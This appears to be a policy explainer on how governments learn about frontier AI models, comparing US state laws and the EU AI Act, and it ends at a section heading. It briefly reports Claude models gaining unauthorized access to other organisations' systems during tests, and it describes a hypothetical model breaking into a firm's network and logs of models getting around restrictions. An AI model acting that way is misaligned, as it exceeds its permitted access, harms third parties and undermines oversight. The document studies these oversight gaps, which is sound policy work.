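# How Governments Get Information About Frontier AI Models

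## What governments want to know about frontier AI, and how they can find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and several governments now try to learn what the models can do, what harm they might cause and what precautions their developers take. There is no common legal definition. American and European laws identify such models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, but set different thresholds.

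Much of governments' concern is about tail risk, the risk of an unlikely but extremely harmful outcome, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over an AI system. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could restrain advanced AI, warns that if governments lack visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Visibility means what a government can find out about a model, its developer and its risks. At a minimum, the paper recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for employees who come forward. It also recommends paying special attention to progress in automating AI research, because governments would need to act before systems that can automate it exist.

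### Why developers know more

Developers know which data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey written for policymakers, observes that much of this information never leaves the company. Developers have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure.

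Once a model is on sale, outsiders can provide some of the information governments lack. Customers complain, researchers run experiments and journalists write about the results. Outsiders can't do this when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the internal version may also be riskier. Companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. It describes a circular problem for internal AI systems, in which regulators need information to oversee them but can compel companies to provide it only if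 oversight already exists.

Tail risk makes the information deficit worse. A transport ministry can count road accidents to see whether a new rule reduces them, but governments cannot do this for AI catastrophes because there is no series of past catastrophes to count, and waiting for one would mean acting too late. Public records of smaller accidents help only a little. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found more than 2,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, but they covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses or anticipated risks. The useful evidence about tail risk therefore consists largely of precursors recorded on developers' servers, such as a test in which a model shows a dangerous skill or a log in which it gets around a restriction.

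Developers may not have read everything in their own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and how that search missed some transcripts. Staff came across the missing ones in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, and a scan of them turned up a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The company had not known about the January incident for some seven months, so no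 government could have learned of it in that time by asking.

### Five channels and a fallback

Governments can get information about frontier AI through five main channels. Each may rest on a statutory duty (a legal obligation with a penalty for breach) or a voluntary arrangement (a pledge or agreement that a developer may decline or leave without legal penalty).

The earliest channel is training-run notification, in which a developer tells the government that it is training, or will train, a model above a set size. Size usually means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Officials learn little about danger from the notice, because even the developer does not yet know what the finished model will be able to do, but they do learn whom to question and when.

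Developers write their own safety reports. A safety framework sets out how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks; a system card describes one model's abilities, tests and safeguards; a risk report makes the company's case for how much severe risk its models pose at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and argues from numbered claims, such as "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* singled this out as the most serious thing in the report.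 A government testing the public product would have been unlikely to find the gap, which the company's report revealed four months after it had closed.

Testing access lets a government body or another outsider run its own experiments on a model. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the model's public release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do this work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI had agreements with five developers by mid-2026. Testers do not have to take the developer's word for a result, but they depend on the developer for the version of the model they receive and the time they have with it.

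Governments learn from incident reports that something has gone wrong. Laws differ on what counts as an incident. California's, for example, defines "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Incident reports provide the firmest evidence because they concern events rather than forecasts, but governments receive them only after an incident has happened and the developer has noticed it.

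Lastly, governments can learn from people with inside knowledge, including employees who take concerns to the authorities and outside assessors whom companies let in. For assessors, the terms of access matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on much deeper access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Officials who read the published text therefore see METR's conclusions without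 most of the evidence behind them.

Governments can back up the five channels with subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony, which need no special AI law. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general served one on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state was investigating a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It sought details of model security and risks, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News'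 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena can get more information from a company than any routine report, but investigators need some reason to send one, and both of these inquiries began after problems had become public.

### Five questions for comparing regimes

Laws and agreements on frontier AI use similar words for quite different obligations. Five questions bring out the differences:

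1. Whom does the rule or agreement cover?
2. At what stage of a model's life does it apply: training, internal use, release or afterwards?
3. What must the developer show: a summary, the underlying test results, or the model itself?
4. Does anyone outside the company check what it shows?
5. Can the state compel it?

The fourth and fifth are easy to confuse. A company may face a heavy fine for failing to file a report that nobody verifies, and an outside tester may check a model thoroughly under an agreement that the company can end at any time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, took "trust but verify" as its motto, but verification has proved much harder to legislate than trust. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either California's or New York's law.

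### One model, from January to June

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on timing. A developer starts training a model in January. Its engineers begin using the model internally in March, to write code and run experiments, and the company releases it to the public in May. In June, the model breaks into another firm's network while working for a customer. The internal logs from March already contain a milder case of the same behaviour, but nobody has read those entries.

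| Channel | Earliest useful date | What the government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run notification | January, or shortly before | That the model is coming, who is building it and roughly how large it is |
| Safety reports | March, if a duty reaches internal use; otherwise May | The developer's own view of abilities, risks and safeguards |
| Testing access | April or early May, if the developer shares the model before release | What the model can do in the government's own tests |
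| Incident reports | June, once the developer notices the break-in | What happened and, later, why |
| Insiders and outside assessors | Any time from January for an employee; for an assessor, whenever the company grants access | Concerns, practices and possibly logs that no report mentions |
| Subpoena | June or later, in practice | Internal documents, including the March logs |

The weeks from March to May are the hardest for a government to observe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose four kinds of information about models in internal use: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If the developer disclosed all of this in March, the government would learn that a capable new model was in internal use and what limits applied to it. It would not learn about the warning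 in the logs unless someone had checked them.

Periodic reporting also leaves gaps. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months. If the summaries follow calendar quarters, the first could cover only a few weeks of this model's use, and the second would be due around the end of June, after the break-in. Kwon and Casper note that the law also does not define which changes to a system require an update between reports.

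Testing in April might catch the behaviour if the testers gave the model a task like the customer's and similar freedom to act. A short test of the model's knowledge would probably miss it. The developer would have to report the break-in within 15 days of discovering it under California's general rule, or within 72 hours under New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. The March episode would most likely come to light last, through a subpoena or the company's own search of its logs. Only an employee or an assessor who had read those logs could have reported it before release.

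### Early arguments for state monitoring

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the case for systematic government monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that governments were learning about AI too slowly and haphazardly, mostly through occasional meetings with experts. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, they wrote, even though both had spent years in open research. Governments already used inflation figures to run economic policy and traffic data to plan roads, and they argued that AI could be monitored in the same way.

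Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure and monitor AI. Measurement meant gathering information to reduce uncertainty about a chosen question, such as how well a system performs for different groups of people. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement to detect changes. Most of the information was public, in research papers, scores on standard tests, and products on the market. One example to follow was the US standards agency NIST, which in 2019 had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking computing power for early warning. Research on language models had tied the amount of computation used in training to a system's potential for benefit and harm, so a government that tracked where large amounts were in use could tell early who was likely to build highly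 capable systems. The later idea of training-run notification rests on much the same reasoning.

In a footnote, they imagined that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect, though elsewhere they allowed that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging security threats. Under this scheme, governments would get a hint of the invented model from computing use in January, then learn very little until May. Forgoing privileged access mattered less in 2021 than it would now, when developers increasingly use highly capable models internally.

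Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful technology that states lacked the tools to address, officials would be unpleasantly surprised and legislate in haste, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. The second prediction was right at least about the surprise. CSIS recounts that the restricted release in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities, led a White House hostile to regulation to consider government review before release. In June it settled for a voluntary framework. The monitoring they proposed in 2021 probably would not have softened that surprise, because no customer could have examined Mythos beforehand.

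In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues, ten researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, proposed that developers report information that only they had. They argued this would raise awareness of risks, push companies towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough information to regulate sensibly. The information included current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests before and after release, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Details of how a company builds a model would go only to government. Information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers reported too.

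Kolt and colleagues recognised that reporting could expose trade secrets, damage reputations and put a cautious company at a disadvantage against rivals that don't report. The most awkward objection is that a company required to disclose the results of its safety tests may test less rigorously to limit its liability. They proposed safe harbours, legal provisions that would shield a company from liability arising from its reports. They also suggested that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Only their regulatory version includes legal sanctions for false reporting and approved auditors to detect it.

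A state that receives such reports also needs secure systems, technical staff, legal authority and independence. Kolt and colleagues called this capacity a new "muscle" for governments to develop. They did not settle when developers should report. A developer might report a fixed number of days before release, or when a model crossed a threshold of capability or risk, though they thought such a threshold could be harder to define.

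## The case for published safety reports backed by law: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have made safety reporting, which used to be voluntary, a legal requirement. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two states have adopted laws that copy most of it. All three laws let a developer choose its own safety practices but require it to publish them. The state can fine a large developer for describing those practices inaccurately or failing to follow them.

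### Trust, then check

One argument for letting developers choose their own precautions is that they know much more than officials do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, government bodies check the claims, and legislators can write stricter rules later if the evidence supports them.

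The approach comes from the 2025 California report on frontier AI, which drew a lesson from cigarette makers that knew smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the comparison and presents the bill as a way to get AI companies' knowledge of risks out early. The committee also said that voluntary system cards varied so much in depth that readers could wrongly conclude that some models were safer than others.

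When a safety report is published, rival developers, academics and customers can check it, as can the company's own engineers, who know whether it is true. Only a handful of officials read a confidential report, and they may not have the expertise to spot a weak argument. If a published report makes specific claims and the law fines false ones, any reader can supply evidence against them, so the state gets a good deal of checking without having to hire people to do it.

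The Carnegie report's writers have professional ties to its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic, and another member of the writing group now works at Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives reports under SB 53. Even so, they don't claim that the law is sufficient, and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

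### SB 53, step by step

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive, reproduces the enacted text. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies above set levels of training compute and revenue. The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

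A large developer must first write and publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the precautions tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of internal use. The law does not specify the thresholds or precautions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A company that used no outside assessors could therefore presumably satisfy that item by saying so.

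The developer must review the framework every year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment, but it has to do so publicly.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, which reveal almost nothing about danger. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies SB 53. The law sets no waiting period, so officials may first read the report on the day the public gets the model.

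Developers may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to read the full text, so an investigator would probably need a subpoena.

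The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow one's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this fine.

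The good-faith exemption matters a great deal for tail risk. In the previous section's hypothetical, nobody had read a warning from March in the model's internal logs. The developer could still publish a reassuring transparency report in May without violating the ban, provided its belief was honest and reasonable. It would break the law only if its framework had promised that staff would review those logs. The duty to follow one's own framework therefore catches negligence better, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. SB 53 relies on public embarrassment to counter that incentive.

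### What the public does not see

Under SB 53, the framework and the transparency report are public. Three other kinds of document go to the state in confidence: summaries of risk assessments for internal use, reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from employees. The legislature exempted all three from California's public records law because it found that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must report anonymised, aggregated information about incidents to the governor and legislature each year, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports.

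An earlier draft of California's law would have made the internal-use assessments public too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that answered opponents' concerns in September 2025. The argument that many readers can check a company's reports therefore applies only to models that the company releases. For models in internal use, only the few Cal OES officials whom the law allows to see the summaries can do the checking.

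### What California gave up

SB 53 is California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. The first, SB 1047, passed both houses in late August 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have regulated developers' conduct directly. It would have required them to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a frontier model, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the law's scope.

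SB 53 contains none of this. It also lacks three provisions of SB 1047 that would have given the state more information:

- Developers would have had to hire outside auditors to assess their compliance.
- The attorney general could have requested unredacted copies of safety records.
- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model, which could have exposed a developer that had told nobody.

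The penalties shrank as well. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offence, and up to 30 per cent for repeat offences. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits are $10 million and $30 million.

In his veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. It responds to his objection mainly by having the state's Department of Technology review the definitions each year and recommend changes. Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad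 actors", and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. One version required annual outside audits starting in 2030. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The September 2025 amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, though the committee warned that some positions might predate the latest changes.

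### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to tension between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the Act's whole article with one modelled on SB 53.

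Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The enacted texts differ mainly as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Cal OES; the attorney general for employee reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
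| Power to make further rules | Narrow: Cal OES may recognise equivalent federal incident rules | Broad, held by the Department of Financial Services | No general power in the Act's operative sections |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

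The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more in the framework than California's SB 53 does. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* suggests that "handles" may call for slightly more practical detail, or may make no difference. New York's rulemaking power could matter much more. If it is as broad as Davis Wright Tremaine says, the Department of Financial Services could define how much detail is enough, and raise the standard as models improve, without going back to the legislature. California's officials have no comparable power, so they must work with the detail companies offer or persuade a court that it falls short of the statute.

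New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but includes nothing about its models. The department can charge a company $1,000 a day if its statement is missing or false. Illinois has a similar requirement. Both filings give officials a contact at each company, but they don't notify officials of training runs, because a company files for itself and not for each model.

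Illinois's audit requirement is its largest departure from the Californian model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have met the law's framework and reporting requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

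The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also gets the redacted copy. The Act allows the developer to keep its redactions even when the agency or the attorney general asks for access. It also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the state might obtain one some other way.

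An audit of this kind could have found that the March logs in the hypothetical case went unread, if the developer had promised to review them. It therefore addresses the weakness of SB 53, under which nobody outside the company routinely compares the framework with what staff do. But the auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the promises were good enough, so a company that promised little could pass. No audit report is due until at least 2028, so there is no record yet of what these audits find.

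According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's bill once contained a similar audit requirement, which negotiators quietly removed after months of heavy industry influence. The centre also describes fierce lobbying against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

### Cost, compelled speech and the patchwork

These three laws largely spare start-ups, whose compliance costs particularly concern opponents of state laws. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a smaller developer of a frontier model has to provide little more at release than the basic facts in a transparency report. The large companies were already doing much of the work. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had been publishing frameworks voluntarily.

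That reply invites a different complaint, that a law requiring mostly what companies were already doing may give governments little information they could not already read. The legislature answered that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. A statutory duty also prevents a company from abandoning publication when competition tightens, and makes false statements punishable by a fine, although $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Audits do impose a new cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audit requirement significant and without equivalent in the other two states. Auditors may also be scarce. California's legislators doubted in 2025 that there would be enough qualified auditors before 2030, and Illinois requires them two years sooner.

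The constitutional objection is that the First Amendment bars a state from forcing a company to speak. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, the US Supreme Court has given states more room to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about goods and services. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court that covers California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that its view of when a model becomes catastrophically dangerous is also a contested opinion. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company choose its own definitions, and that disclosing the risks of its own product is more like giving a safety warning than taking a position on hate speech. This reply is strongest for release dates and test results,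 and weaker for a company's judgments about unlikely catastrophes, which are what governments most want to read.

A third complaint is that there are too many regimes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a common template taking shape, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argued that New York had harmonised its rules with California's. The enacted texts mostly support the second view. Their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match almost word for word, and a company could use one framework and one transparency report in all three states if it wrote them to New York's standard of detail. However, the states differ in their deadlines for reporting incidents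 and their requirements for audits and company filings, and New York could later use its rulemaking power to widen these differences.

### Federal preemption

Congress could pass a law that preempts, or overrides, the states' rules. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted two failed attempts to do so by April 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which the law firm Alston & Bird says was meant to challenge burdensome state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state regulation. Hayden notes that the administration named the RAISE Act among the laws it objected to.

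An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot repeal a state statute by itself. When he signed the Illinois law in July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. In November the Carnegie report still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses, and offered California's experience as evidence for a future national policy.

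The state laws already allow for a federal regime to replace some of their requirements. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole Act by following a federal regime, but only if that regime also required independent audits.

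## The case for a regulator that holds the file: the European Union and South Korea

Under California's law, a reader who finds a safety report too thin cannot demand more information. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a regulator that power. Officials can demand a developer's full documents, ask further questions and, if the answers fall short, examine the model itself. South Korea has a much weaker system, in which companies send safety results to a ministry.

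A confidential file lets a regulator see what companies cannot safely publish. A public report that showed exactly how far a model got in planning a biological attack, or which requests got past its filters, would help attackers, and details of training would help competitors. A developer can give all of this to officials who must keep it secret. Those officials can then read the evidence behind a conclusion that the public has to take on trust, and ask why a test is missing. But the many outside readers that California relies on never see the file, so oversight depends much more on the officials' skill.

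### What developers owe under the AI Act

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which is roughly its name for frontier models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a file under the Act covers more than tail risk. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

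Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company budgets for computing long before it finishes training, so the second condition can bring the notice forward by months. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the total computing for training before the main run starts. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* states, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

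The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not describe what the model can do. A developer may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody has reported it. If a model starts training in January and reaches the public in May, the Commission should hear of it in January.

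Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires developers to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and hand it over "upon request". For the riskiest models, this documentation includes test results and a description of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers do not have to file the documentation, so much of it stays with the company until an official asks for it.

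Article 55 contains the main safety duties. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Only the incident-reporting duty requires developers to send the government information without being asked. For the other duties, the Act left what to file, and when, largely to a code of practice.

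### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. Signing the Code is voluntary, but compliance is compulsory whether or not a developer signs. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

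Signatories first write a safety framework. They must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. They then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office should have the framework at least about a week before release, and usually much sooner.

The more revealing document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory must give the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify the release by explaining why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it left, and what circumstances would make that reasoning fail. It must also describe the principles the model is meant to follow, how the company tested the model, and how it protects the model from theft. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at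 least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these samples to judge whether a test was any good, which they can't do from a score alone.

| | Public report under California's SB 53 | Model Report under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A summary and the results | The full reasoning for accepting the risk, with its assumptions and safety margin |
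| Test evidence | No raw material | Random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their reports where available, or the reasons for not using any |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, security and other listed reasons | Only where national security law requires them |
| Later updates | A new report for a new or substantially modified model | When the justification weakens, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |

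This comparison covers only what the rules require. Some developers publish more than California requires, and Anthropic already argues a case in its public risk reports, as developers should in a Model Report. Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filed versions are as full as the Code calls for. Under the Code, signatories are expected to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

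If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require a company to wait for the office to finish reading its report before releasing a model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the website Lawfare. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

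Meta still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, a developer outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns, as Christoph notes, that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail. A company that refuses to sign may therefore disclose as much as one that signs, but only if the AI Office has the time to pursue it.

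### The powers behind the requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Article 91 to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

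If those answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that the paperwork was inadequate. It can do this in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission describes as 60 independent experts. The office has to consult the board of national representatives for either kind of evaluation.

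The Act mentions access through an API, the interface through which software connects to a model, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted that July, also lets officials ask for the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. They can also order the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests. Otherwise the developer could read the questions and train the next version to answer them.

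The same regulation lets the Commission block a model's release as an interim measure if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of an infringement. It also includes a rule for sharing information in real time or close to it, which could support something like the live monitoring that nuclear inspectors have. The rule covers only how the sharing would work and does not require any developer to set it up.

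Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, while California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. Article 101 applies the same maximum to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for those failures.

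The EU can fine a developer for negligent as well as intentional violations, whereas California's ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Suppose, in the January-to-May example, the Commission asked whether the model had misbehaved during internal use, and the company said no without checking its March logs. The Commission could argue that the answer was negligently misleading, which gives the company a reason to read its logs before it replies.

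The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change these duties and powers. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, by up to 16 months. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes and confirms that the obligations for general-purpose models continue to apply. The amendments also added to the AI Office's work by requiring it to supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a provision that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The provision is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular sum.

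### What the AI Office has done since August

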